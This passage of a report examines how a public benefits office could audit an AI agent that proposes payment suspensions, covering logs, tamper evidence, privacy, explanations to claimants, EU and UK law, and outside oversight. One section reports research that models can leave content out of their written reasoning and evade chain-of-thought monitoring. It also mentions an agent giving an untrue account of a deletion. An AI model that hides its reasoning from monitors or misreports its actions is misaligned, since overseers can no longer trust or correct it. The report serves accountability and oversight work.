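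Each deployer sets its own thresholds for most of these metrics, and Nian and colleagues offer no guidance on how high they should be. The benefits office could require complete records for all suspensions, since it handles only about 400 proposals a month, and accept a few missing fields for routine reads. It should not rely on the decidability rate alone, because if compliance with 19 of 20 rules can be determined from the log, the rate is 95 per cent even if the remaining rule is the one on suspensions.

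### Can the records show that approval came first?

The office's most important rule is that nobody may suspend a payment without a caseworker's prior approval. To check a suspension, an auditor needs a record of its case, amount, start date and time. She also needs a record of the approval that shows the same three details, the caseworker's identity and the time of the caseworker's decision. *Compliance* requires the case, amount and start date to match and the approval to come before the suspension.

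Suppose the log has every field except the time of approval. It then cannot show whether a caseworker approved each suspension beforehand or the office added the approvals later to tidy its records. Nian and colleagues would call a rule requiring prior approval undecidable here. Their formal result is that if a rule requires a certain field and no relevant entry contains it, the record cannot show whether the rule was followed, however many events it includes. They concede that this is not a deep result, but it is useful because it means the office has to choose its log fields by working backwards from its rules.

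The result is slightly too strict for individual cases. Suppose the office suspended 380 payments in a month, and 376 have a matching approval with no recorded time. The auditor cannot tell whether those 376 were violations. The other 4 have no approval, so she can already call them violations if she has good reason to believe the log is complete.

Logged times can mislead. If the approval and payment systems' clocks differ by two minutes, a genuine approval may appear to come too late, or a late one may appear to be in time. It is safer if the payment system stores the approval's reference number with the suspension and a single log numbers all events in order. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) also emphasises creating each entry when the event happens instead of reconstructing it at the end of a run.

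This method works only for rules that software can check from fixed fields. Software can check that a caseworker approved the suspension first, but not that the caseworker considered the evidence properly. A caseworker who approved 400 proposals without reading any of them would leave a perfect record, so the office still has to test whether its approval process works.

The record is needed even though the payment system rejects any suspension without a caseworker's credential, because someone may have switched that control off for a week, or two caseworkers may have shared a login. Nian and colleagues add that blocked actions also need records, because somebody has to explain them. At the benefits office, a sudden rise in blocked suspensions could be the first sign of a faulty update or an attack.

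### Protecting the records from alteration

An approval time proves little if someone could have changed it afterwards. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection:

| Level | Protection | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | None | Anyone with write access can change an entry unnoticed |
| 1: append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries | No cryptographic link would reveal a change inside an entry |
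| 2: hash-chained | A change to one entry breaks the links after it | Someone who controls the whole log can rebuild the chain |
| 3: signed | Outsiders can check a digital signature without relying on the original system | Whoever holds the signing key can sign a false entry |

A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from data, and any change to the data produces a different one. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, the hash of each log entry depends on the previous hash, the entry's number and its content:

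*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *i*, *e*ᵢ)

If someone changes entry 50, its hash changes and no longer matches the value stored in entry 51. A person with full control of the log could recalculate every hash from entry 50 onwards. To detect that, the office has to regularly store the latest hash in a place it cannot alter. It could send the hash each night to an outside body, which would later notice that the rebuilt log produced a different value.

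Checking a chain means recalculating all of it. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) instead uses a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until one remains. To prove that one entry belongs to a log of 10,000, the office would need 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes. An auditor could then verify the entry about one tenant without seeing anyone else's. Zhang's system does not protect against an administrator with full control of the machine, so it too needs an outside copy of the final hash.

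If a supplier exports an unprotected log and signs it on the day of the audit, the signature shows that nobody has changed the file since then, but not that it was unaltered before it was signed. The agent must also be unable to edit its own log. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), NIST's cybersecurity centre calls for logs that resist tampering by the agent systems. At the benefits office, the harness and the databases should write the entries, and the agent's account should have no write access to the log.

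A log can be intact but incomplete. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* reports tests in which several programs wrote to one log at the same time. The log lost 9.66 per cent of its records with two writers and 31.32 per cent with eight, without any warning. At the lower rate, the benefits office would lose the records of about 39 of its 400 approval decisions a month. These figures come from a single system, and a better design may lose nothing. The assessor can check for lost records by running eight copies of the agent at once and comparing the number of changes in the database with the number of entries in the log.

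### How strong is the evidence on auditability?

Nian and colleagues support their argument with three experiments, all of which used their own tools.

The first scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects and reported 617 security findings, of which it classed 269 as critical. Almost two-thirds concerned tools that accept unchecked input from a model. The researchers argue that a system with such basic faults is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This evidence is indirect, because a program's security does not determine the quality of its logs. Some of the 617 findings may also be false alarms. When the researchers scanned another project, OpenClaw, with a later version of the same tool, an automatic filter classed 615 of the 680 findings as probable false alarms. Most of those reflected OpenClaw's deliberate approach to plugins, so the share of false alarms may be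 lower in the six projects.

The second experiment measured the delay added by Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained audit entry. The median delay over 1,000 calls was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 per cent of the delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. If the benefits agent made five calls per case, or 50,000 a month, the total delay would be about seven minutes. False alarms would take more time. Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, the office would have 600 false alarms a month, which would take 50 hours of staff time if each took five minutes to handle. The office could avoid most of this work by recording every call but using only a few simple rules to decide which calls to block.

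The third experiment tested what an auditor can recover without logs by hiding a statistical signal in each agent's text, so that someone with the key could later tell which agent wrote which part. In teams of four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87 per cent of tokens correctly. In a harder test, with all agent identifiers removed, it attributed only 22 to 24 per cent at the level of whole agents, compared with at most 4 per cent for other methods. This might give an investigator a lead, but it is far too weak to assign blame. The method also cannot recover a missing approval or show whether someone complied with a rule. It would be little use to the benefits office, which has a single agent and mainly needs to know what that agent read and who approved its proposals.

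The second experiment is the most useful for a deployer because it shows that overhead is a poor reason for keeping weak records. The researchers did not examine commercial systems, so the experiments do not show how common weak records are in them. They also did not carry out a complete audit of a single system, from its records to a verdict. Wang and colleagues, who were not part of the group, also found few reports of tamper-evident records in the systems they surveyed.

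Nian and colleagues also provide an "Auditability Card", with one question for each of the five conditions and a sixth about what happens when logs are missing. The benefits office could require its suppliers to complete the card before signing a contract. It should then check the answers by asking someone outside the project to reconstruct 20 randomly chosen past suspensions from the records alone.

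### Keeping evidence without copying the housing files

A complete log of the benefits agent's activity would duplicate much of the housing files. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that such a log may hold the full task, the model's intermediate reasoning, personal data and details of access tokens, which makes it a valuable target for thieves. Protecting the log against tampering adds to the problem. Oswal (2026) observes in *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* that deleting an entry breaks the chain that provides this protection, so the most sensitive data can end up in the part of the system that is hardest to change.

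Nian and colleagues argue that organisations should consider privacy when they design their records, but should not give up on auditing because of it. They acknowledge that they have not worked out how to reconcile privacy with auditing, though several recent designs try to do so.

Oswal sorts the fields of each action into three tiers. The log receives the first tier unchanged, a less revealing version of the second, and nothing from the third. For a letter from the benefits agent, the tiers might look like this:

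| Field | Tier | What the log receives |
|---|---|---|
| Type of letter | Needed for a rule and not identifying | "Payslip request" |
| Postal address | Needed for a rule but identifying | Whether it matches the claimant's address on file |
| Text of the letter | Not needed for any rule | Nothing |

Before removing anything, the software computes a hash of all the original fields and records it in the log. An auditor who obtains the original data can recompute the hash and confirm that this was the letter the agent sent. The office can also move a field to another tier without invalidating old entries, because the hash does not depend on the tiers.

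The design relies on the program that holds the data to compute the hash, so a malicious or faulty program could enter a false one. Oswal reports that an early version of one filter kept the identifier it was supposed to remove. The system runs only in a few private pilots. A hash can also reveal a predictable value, such as monthly income, because a computer could try every plausible amount in less than a second. Hashing many fields together makes this harder, as does adding a random secret that the office stores separately and later deletes.

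Another approach is to keep sensitive content outside the permanent record. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a draft standard for people and agents working together, recommends references, hashes and separate encrypted storage, though it states that it has not fully solved confidentiality. The system in *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted content of old entries after a set period and adds an entry recording the erasure. The chain still passes its checks because the hashes cover fingerprints of the content, not the encrypted copy. An auditor can still see that a decision was made and what the outcome was, but nobody can read the tenant's details.

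The benefits office could combine these ideas in three stores:

| Store | Contents | Who has access | When the office deletes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit chain | Event number, time, action, names of the fields read, record versions, links, rule results, approver and hashes | Auditors and the assessor | When the last period for a legal challenge ends |
| Evidence store | The values behind each decision, letters and stated reasons, encrypted separately for each case | Caseworkers and appeals staff working on that case | When the period for appealing the decision ends |
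| Technical log | Timings and error codes, without personal data | The supplier's engineers | After 30 days |

The audit chain still contains personal data, because the office can connect a case number to a tenant and an approval to a member of staff. The office should therefore start a new chain each year so that it can delete an old one in full. It should also record who opens the evidence store and why. Otherwise, a curious employee could use the store to read medical letters that the agent's permissions were designed to hide.

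This arrangement keeps lineage usable after the details are deleted. To find the 22 suspensions, staff need the links between record versions, reviews and proposals, but not the incomes. If the national agency discovered its mistake after the office had emptied the evidence store, staff could still identify the affected tenants, but they would have to ask for payslips again to work out what each tenant was owed. The office can reduce that risk by keeping the evidence for suspensions longer than the evidence for the other 9,600 or so reviews a month, most of which nobody will ever dispute.

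The law may also set a minimum period for keeping logs. Under Articles 12 and 19 of the EU's AI Act, as Zhang describes them, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, and the logs must be kept for at least six months. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes decisions by public authorities on essential benefits, so it would probably cover the benefits agent. An amendment postponed these rules to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Older guides give the earlier starting date of August 2026. Most of the technical standards that would help an office show compliance are still in development. The six-month minimum does not justify keeping everything for longer.

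Deleting a log entry does not delete other copies of the data. In their survey, Lahjouji and Colaco found no mechanism that removes data an agent has already written to its memory or to a search index. The lineage graph can help staff find the copies. When the assessor tests whether the office has deleted a case, she should also check that the audit chain is still intact and that the forward trace still finds the case number.

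## Explaining decisions and correcting wrong ones

Good records let an auditor establish which income figure the agent read and who approved a suspension. The claimant needs to know whether the decision about her is wrong and, if so, how to get it changed.

Suppose a tenant told the benefits office in April that she earned £1,600 a month. In October, the agent finds September earnings of £1,900 in the income register. The office suspends payments when income has risen by more than 10 per cent since the last review, a threshold that an authorised official has now adopted. The agent proposes a suspension and a caseworker approves it. But £300 of the September figure was back pay, which neither the agent nor the caseworker noticed.

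### Four kinds of explanation

The office could explain four different things to this tenant:

| Subject of the explanation | Example | What she could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | We suspend payments when earnings have risen by more than 10 per cent since the last review | Whether the rule is lawful and applies to her |
| The data used | You declared £1,600 a month in April; the register shows £1,900 for September | Whether a figure is wrong or unusual |
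| The steps taken | Software proposed the suspension on 10 October; a caseworker approved it on 12 October | Whether someone with authority really decided |
| What would have changed the result | At £1,760 or less, we would not have suspended your payment | Whether her back pay made the difference |

An explanation of the rule is the easiest to write, because the same paragraph can go in every letter, but on its own it helps the tenant least. She cannot tell from it that the office used her September earnings. Once she sees the figure of £1,900, she may remember the back pay. She can then see from the fourth explanation that the back pay matters, because without it she earned £1,600, which is below £1,760.

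Computer scientists call the fourth kind a counterfactual explanation. If the rule is numerical, the office can calculate the explanation, as in £1,600 × 1.1 = £1,760. If the agent has interpreted free text, such as a letter about who lives in the flat, the office can't calculate it, but an engineer can change one fact in a copy of the case and run the agent five times on each version. If the agent proposes a suspension every time with the original letter but only once with the altered one, the fact probably influenced the proposal. The office still should not tell the tenant that this fact was decisive, because the caseworker made the decision and might have interpreted the letter differently.

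### Why a model's own account is weak evidence

An agent asked to explain a suspension may give an answer that is plausible but untrue, as with PocketOS's agent after the deletion, because the model cannot reliably inspect the calculation behind its earlier proposal. Asking the agent is the easiest way to get an explanation, but a claimant given a false explanation would dispute the wrong thing.

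Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text is better evidence than an account written afterwards because it can affect the answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend monitoring it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They warn that such monitoring misses some misbehaviour and could stop working as developers change how they build models.

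More recent evidence supports the warning. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. According to a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their working and are better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to. The institute gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

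The institute was studying how to catch unsafe behaviour, not how to explain benefit decisions, but its results are relevant to both because both uses assume that the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. If a model can reach an answer without writing down its working, a factor can influence the result without appearing in the text. The benefits office should therefore treat written reasoning as a lead. If it mentions a tenant's clinic visits, the assessor has good grounds to investigate, but she cannot take their omission as evidence that they played no part.

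### Rebuilding the explanation from records

In its *Technical primer* (2026), the institute defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, its outputs and other available evidence. The benefits office has plenty of evidence about actions, so it can explain a suspension without relying on the model:

1. Take the reason from the caseworker's decision record, with the version of the rule in force that day.
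2. Follow the lineage links to the exact income records that the agent read and the caseworker saw.
3. Redo the calculation in ordinary software. Here, (1,900 − 1,600) ÷ 1,600 gives a rise of 18.75 per cent.
4. Calculate the figure at which the result would have changed.
5. Compare all this with the reason the agent gave. If they differ, hold the suspension and return the case to a caseworker.

A template can turn the results into a letter. If a language model writes the letter instead, software should check every amount and date against the records before anyone sends it.

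An explanation rebuilt like this shows that the evidence satisfied the rule, but not why the agent looked for that evidence. If the agent searched more thoroughly for extra income in files with foreign surnames, the office would be discriminating even if every letter were accurate, and no tenant could discover this from her own letter. The assessor could test for it by running the agent on pairs of closed cases that differ only in the surname and comparing how often it proposes a suspension.

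The rebuilt explanation also repeats the office's mistake about the back pay, because the 18.75 per cent is calculated correctly but from an unusual month. The explanation is still useful because it shows the £1,900 to the one person who knows why her pay was high.

### A bad notice and a good one

A bad notice might read:

> Our system has identified a change in your circumstances that affects your entitlement. We have suspended your housing benefit in line with our policy. We use artificial intelligence responsibly to make our service faster and fairer. For more information, please see our privacy notice.

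The tenant cannot tell from this what changed, when the payment will stop, whether a person looked at her case or how to object. The sentence about artificial intelligence reassures her without telling her anything. A better notice would be:

> We plan to suspend your housing benefit from 1 November. Unless we change this decision, we will not pay the £640 due that day. We suspend payments when earnings have risen by more than 10 per cent since the last review. In April you told us that you earned £1,600 a month. The national income register shows £1,900 for September, which is 18.75 per cent more. If the September figure had been £1,760 or less, we would not be planning to suspend your benefit. AI software compared these figures on 10 October and proposed the suspension. A caseworker checked the register and your file, and approved it on 12 October. If a figure is wrong, or if September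 was unusual because of overtime, a bonus or back pay, you can tell us by phone, in writing or in person, and you do not need a form. An officer who has not worked on your case will review it and can cancel the suspension. If you contact us by 26 October, we will keep paying you until that officer decides. If you still disagree, you can appeal to the tribunal, and we will tell you how.

The statement that a caseworker checked the register must be true. If the approval record shows that she spent 20 seconds on the case and never opened the register, the office has given the tenant false information about how the decision was made. The software that fills in the template should therefore take this sentence from the record, and stop the letter if the record does not support it.

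The office should also test the notice on claimants before using it, for example by asking 20 of them which figure they would question and how. If 14 answer both questions correctly, the success rate is 70 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval about 46 to 88 per cent), which is enough to show that the notice needs more work.

The tenant's landlord is also affected, but he needs a different letter because the office cannot tell him what she earns. It can tell him that a payment has stopped, when it expects to decide on any objection, and whom to call.

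### The right to an explanation in the EU

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts some automated decisions. Verfassungsblog (2023) identifies three conditions for it to apply: there is a decision about an individual, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. Suspending a tenant's rent money clearly meets the first and third, so most of the argument is about whether the decision rests solely on automated processing.

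The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted Article 22 broadly in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay a loan, but lenders decided whom to refuse. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, and the German court had found that a poor score nearly always led to a refusal. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people who have never invoked it. The prohibition has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on explicit consent.

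The ruling concerned two separate companies, so it does not settle how Article 22 applies when an agent and a caseworker belong to the same office. But its reasoning transfers fairly easily. If caseworkers reject only 4 of the agent's 400 proposals, 99 per cent of the proposals lead to a suspension, and a claimant's lawyer could argue that the proposal is the real decision. The office would need evidence that its caseworkers agree with the agent because they have checked its work.

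Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The SCHUFA ruling left open how much information this requires, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The court addressed the question in February 2025, in a case where an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision, and a formula alone is not enough. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is the fourth kind of explanation.

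The judgment requires a company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" (quoted in datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). An office that reconstructs a lawful reason for a suspension but omits the agent's part in selecting the case has described only some of the procedure it actually applied. *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (MLex, 2025) reports that if a company believes a full explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to an authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. A supplier's claim of confidentiality therefore does not settle whether the information can be withheld.

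These rulings help a tenant least when her caseworker did a proper review, because Article 22 does not cover decisions with real human involvement. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly fills that gap. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from most of the high-risk systems in Annex III, whether or not a person was involved. If the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the tenant considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right, and she may be unable to rely on it until the postponed rules on high-risk systems take effect. It also entitles her only to an explanation, so she needs another way to get the suspension reversed.

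### What the UK changed

Britain has moved away from the EU's approach. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles do not apply to earlier decisions (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). The ICO describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*).

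| Question | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| May an organisation take significant decisions solely by automated means? | Only under one of three exceptions | Usually, if it provides the safeguards |
| What makes a decision solely automated? | The GDPR has no definition; strong reliance on a score can be enough | The law says there must be "no meaningful human involvement" |
| What is special about health data? | Explicit consent, or a law serving a substantial public interest | Similar limits, even if health data is only part of the basis |
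| Does a person still have a right to an explanation if a human really decided? | Yes, under Article 86, for most high-risk systems | Not under the new articles, though other data protection and benefits law still applies |

The UK safeguards require an organisation to give people information about the decision, let them put their side of the case, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result. The ICO's draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), specifies that the information has to concern the individual decision. Repeating a privacy notice, as the bad letter in effect does, is not enough. The organisation should say which factors contributed, whether data from another organisation influenced the result and what the impact is. It should also use a system that provides an audit trail of the main decision points.

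The health data rule is another reason for the benefits office to keep medical letters away from the agent. If a letter contributed to a suspension and no caseworker was meaningfully involved, the office would have to meet the stricter conditions, according to another part of the draft, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026).

British assessors should check the status of this guidance before relying on it. The ICO's consultation (2026) on the draft closed on 29 May, and in mid-November its report *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO also asked for evidence about agents between 8 October and 20 November. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the answers will inform a statutory code, which the ICO will take into account when enforcing the law.

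### When a caseworker's approval counts

The ICO has long held that human involvement must be more than a "rubber stamp", as it recalls in *Meaningful human involvement*. Its draft guidance sets out what the person should do and be able to do. An assessor can look for evidence of each point:

| What the ICO expects | Evidence at the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Review at a point where it can affect the outcome | Approval times that precede each suspension |
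| Discretion and authority to change the decision | Caseworkers can reject a proposal without a manager's permission, and sometimes do |
| Training in the system's logic, limits and risks | Results from proposals with planted errors |
| Attention to the relevant data | Records that the caseworker opened the register entry and recent case notes |

The ICO uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for good practice. Most items on this list are a "should", but human involvement "must" come before the organisation applies the decision to anyone. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement.

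The ICO also expects the person to meet these standards in every case, and says occasional spot checks are not enough because they leave some decisions unchecked. One office can therefore make both solely automated and human-reviewed decisions in the same month. If caseworkers approved 250 suspensions after reading the evidence and 150 without opening the file, those 150 were probably solely automated, regardless of the procedure manual. In the EU, they could also be unlawful if the statute lets only "an officer" suspend payments, because no exception would cover them.

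The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The regulator also found that many employers were probably relying on solely automated decisions in recruitment, as Chambers reports in *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*.

Agents add a difficulty because they can make the important judgement several steps before the approval. Suppose the benefits agent asks a tenant for a payslip, decides that the photograph she sends is illegible, and later proposes a suspension because she "did not provide evidence". A caseworker who sees only that reason may consider it carefully and still have no influence on the judgement that the photograph was illegible, so the caseworker needs to see the photograph too. *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*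 (Rijo, 2026) reports that the ICO's call for evidence asks how logging can support decisions with several stages, so the regulator has not yet settled on an answer.

The simplest approach is for the office to give every suspended tenant the full notice and a right to review. Sorting suspensions into "automated" and "human" would take time, and the office would sometimes get it wrong. A tenant who has lost her rent money needs the same information either way. However, these safeguards do not make an unlawful automated decision lawful in the EU.

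### The six parts of recourse

A right to object achieves little if the person who hears the objection cannot restart the payment. Recourse has six parts, and the assessor should measure each one separately because an office can do well on five and fail on the sixth.

| Part | What it requires | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The decision, the reasons and the way to object, before the payment stops | Share of test readers who can identify the figure to dispute |
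| A way to contest | Objections by phone, in person or in writing | Share of suspended tenants who object, with and without an adviser |
| A reviewer with authority | Someone who sees the original evidence and can cancel the suspension | Share of reviews in which the reviewer opened that evidence; share of decisions changed |
| Reversal | A restored payment and a corrected record | Days from objection to payment, for the typical case and the slowest tenth |
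| Repair of consequences | Compensation for fees and corrections to anything the office told others | Share of reported losses that the office has made good |
| Correction of similar cases | A search for other people with the same problem | Further errors found for each successful objection |

The ICO distinguishes human involvement, which comes before a decision takes effect, from human intervention, which the person affected requests afterwards. A caseworker's approval is involvement, so it does not replace the later review. According to the draft guidance, the reviewer should have all the data the system used and consider any new evidence from the person affected. The office should also require that the reviewer has not already approved the same suspension. To reduce automation bias, the reviewer should look at the evidence before the agent's summary.

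The legal time limit for responding to a request is too long when rent is at stake. Under the ICO's draft, an organisation must act without undue delay and within a month, or within three months if the request is complex. If the tenant's payment stopped on 1 November and she objected that day, the office could reply on 1 December, when the next rent was due. The better notice avoids this by continuing the payments of anyone who objects by 26 October. Some tenants who owe money back will benefit from the delay, but an overpayment is easier to recover later than a lost home.

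Suppose the tenant is away in October and does not object until 5 November. The reviewer accepts her evidence of back pay on 12 November, and the office sends the £640 the next day. By then, her landlord has charged a £25 late fee and sent a warning about eviction, and the office has told another department that her income had risen. The office should reimburse her for the fee, write to the landlord to explain that the office's error caused the missed payment, and use its lineage records to correct every copy of the £1,900 figure, including the other department's.

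Offices most easily neglect the sixth part, which is to look for other people affected by the same error. Australia's welfare agency neglected it with Robodebt. When the benefits office accepts that the agent misjudged one tenant's case because of back pay, it should look for other tenants whose earnings jumped for a single month.

### What appeals miss

Suppose caseworkers approve all 400 proposals in one month, and 20 of the suspensions are wrong. If a quarter of the wrongly suspended tenants appeal and all of them win, appeals reveal 5 errors and leave 15 undiscovered. At that rate, 180 households a year would wrongly lose their rent money without the office learning of it.

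The office could easily misjudge its error rate from its appeal figures. Suppose that 19 of the 380 correctly suspended tenants also appeal and lose, so that 5 of 24 appeals succeed. The success rate is then 21 per cent, about four times the true error rate of 5 per cent. If the office instead divides the 5 successes by all 400 suspensions, it gets 1.25 per cent, a quarter of the true rate. The ICO advises organisations to monitor how often reviewers change decisions, because frequent changes may indicate a fault in the system. This is good advice, but a low rate of changes does not show that the system works.

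The people who appeal are also unlikely to be typical. Suppose 8 of the 20 wronged tenants have an adviser and 4 of them appeal, while only 1 of the 12 without an adviser does. Four of the five errors the office hears about then concern tenants with advisers, although most of the errors affected tenants without one. If the agent makes a particular mistake with foreign-language payslips, for example, the tenants affected may be the least likely to complain.

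The office therefore has to look for errors itself. Suppose 3 of the 5 successful appeals involved back pay. Staff search the other 376 suspensions for earnings that rose for only one month, and find 28. They review these, then take a random sample of 60 from the remaining 348:

| Method | Suspensions reviewed | Errors found | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 24 | 5 | 15 |
| Search for similar cases | 28 | 8 | 7 |
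| Random sample of the rest | 60 | About 1 | About 6 |

At 15 minutes each, the 88 extra reviews would take 22 hours a month. The search is much more productive than the random sample, but it finds only the kinds of error that someone has already reported. The random sample finds few errors, but it can reveal kinds that nobody has reported, and it is the only one of the three methods that lets the office estimate how many errors remain.

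A single month's sample is too small to rely on. With 7 errors among 348 suspensions, a sample of 60 has a 26 per cent chance of containing none. The office should combine the results of several months, and take a larger sample after any change to the model or the rules. It could also sample more heavily among tenants who rarely appeal, if it adjusts for this when estimating the overall error rate.

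The ICO's draft says spot checks cannot satisfy the right to an individual review because the person affected does not initiate them.

### Do explanations help people to game the rules?

Some officials will object that a tenant who knows the £1,760 limit can arrange to stay below it. According to Inside Privacy, the ICO's guidance recognises the risk that too much information could let people "game the system". Counterfactual explanations increase this risk because they reveal exactly where the limit is. Even if the office never stated the 10 per cent rule, two or three tenants could work it out by comparing their letters.

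Whether that does any harm depends on what the rule measures. The housing-benefit rule measures income, which determines entitlement. A tenant who turns down overtime to stay below the limit is following the rule, because she has earned less. If she asks her employer to move £200 of pay from September to October, she is gaming it, but the office can counter this by averaging actual earnings over several months, if the law allows. If she forges a payslip, the letter has hardly helped her, because the office gets its figures from the register. Benefit rules are usually public anyway, since people need to know what they are entitled to.

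The objection is much stronger for fraud checks. Suppose the office looks for tenants who change their bank details shortly before a review, because this has sometimes been a sign of fraud. The signal is only an indirect clue, since honest tenants change banks too, and a dishonest tenant who knew about it could change her details at another time. The office therefore has a good reason to keep the signal out of its letters, but it should still show the signal to the reviewer, and to a court or regulator that needs it, much as the EU court requires for trade secrets.

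Secrecy is harder to defend once the office stops someone's money. To contest the decision, a tenant needs a specific reason, such as "the register shows that you earned £1,900", rather than "our checks identified a risk". If a check works only while it is secret, the office should use it to choose which cases a person investigates, and suspend a payment only for a reason it can state in the letter to the tenant.

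## Arranging outside oversight

So far, the benefits office has run nearly every check on its own agent. It chooses the test cases, samples the suspensions for review and decides which errors are serious. Staff who have spent a year on a project tend to judge it kindly, even if they are honest. The tribunal is outside the office's control, but it hears only the cases of tenants who appeal.

### What makes a check external

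A reviewer who works for another organisation is not necessarily independent. The assessor should ask four questions about any outside body:

1. Who appoints and pays it, and can the deployer replace it?
2. What can it examine, and who decides that?
3. Can it publish its findings without the deployer's permission?
4. Does anyone have to act on them?

Suppose the head of the benefits office hires a consultancy, which finds that caseworkers approve suspensions without opening the files. If the head can withhold the report and hire a different firm next year, the consultancy is only advising the office and does not provide oversight.

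*Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI* (Skoric, Ghebreab and Sileno) draws similar criteria from older kinds of assessment, including those for privacy, health and the environment. The criteria include independent assessors, publication, and an option to stop using a system if nobody can reduce its harm. The option to stop is important because even a thorough assessment will change little if it can only end in approval.

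The table shows how the main kinds of outside body usually compare, though their powers vary between countries.

| Body | Appointment and pay | Access | Publication | Duty to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection regulator | Set by law; mostly public money or statutory fees | Can demand documents and inspect systems | Can publish its decisions | Can order a deployer to change or stop |
| Court | The state | Evidence in the case before it | Judgments are usually public | Binds the parties |
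| Ombudsman | Usually a parliament or council | Can usually demand files | Usually publishes reports | Usually only recommends |
| National audit office | Set by law; public money | Broad access to public bodies' records | Reports to parliament | Recommends; ministers usually reply |
| Commissioned auditor | The deployer | Whatever the contract allows | Only if the contract allows | Only if the contract or a law requires it |
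| Certifier | The deployer or its supplier | Documents and samples covered by the standard | A certificate, rarely the full findings | Can refuse or withdraw the certificate |
| Public register | The deployer writes its own entry | Only what the entry contains | Public | None |

None of these is strong on every point. A court can end a whole scheme, but only after someone sues. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* recounts that in February 2020 a Dutch court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI, a fraud detection system, unacceptably infringed citizens' privacy. Rulings on individual cases can achieve much less, as with Robodebt.

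Regulators can act without waiting for a lawsuit, but they supervise far more organisations than they can inspect. DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reports the Dutch data protection authority's warning that government agencies still commonly used "ill-considered" algorithms that discriminate against citizens. The benefits office therefore cannot count a regulator as a check just because one exists.

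A certificate is useful only for what its scope covers. If the supplier's certificate is for information security, the certifier has probably never looked at a suspension. Journalists, tenants' groups and auditors can learn from a register entry that there is something to check, although the entry itself doesn't mean anyone has checked it.

### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit has one of the best-documented methods for examining government algorithms. It introduced its framework in *Understanding algorithms* (2021). The auditors developed the framework with many government organisations because the government had no basic requirements of its own. *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, an article in a journal for public auditors, explains that the project also tested whether the framework was useful in practice.

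The framework has five parts, which cover both engineering and governance. The questions below adapt them to the benefits office:

| Part of the framework | Question for any benefits algorithm | Further question for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | Who is responsible for the algorithm? | Who approves changes to its instructions and memory? |
| Model and data | Are the results correct and free of bias? | Does the same case get the same result on repeated runs? |
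| Privacy | Is the use of personal data lawful and limited? | What does the agent read on the way to its answer, and what does it keep? |
| General IT controls | Who has access, and who controls changes? | Which tools can the agent call, and with whose authority? |
| Ethics | Is the use fair, and can people understand it? | Does a caseworker make the decision or only confirm it? |

For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the auditors used a risk analysis to choose nine algorithms, each from a different organisation. Some helped staff, for instance by finding the right address for a traffic fine. Others partly automated decisions, including those on housing benefit.

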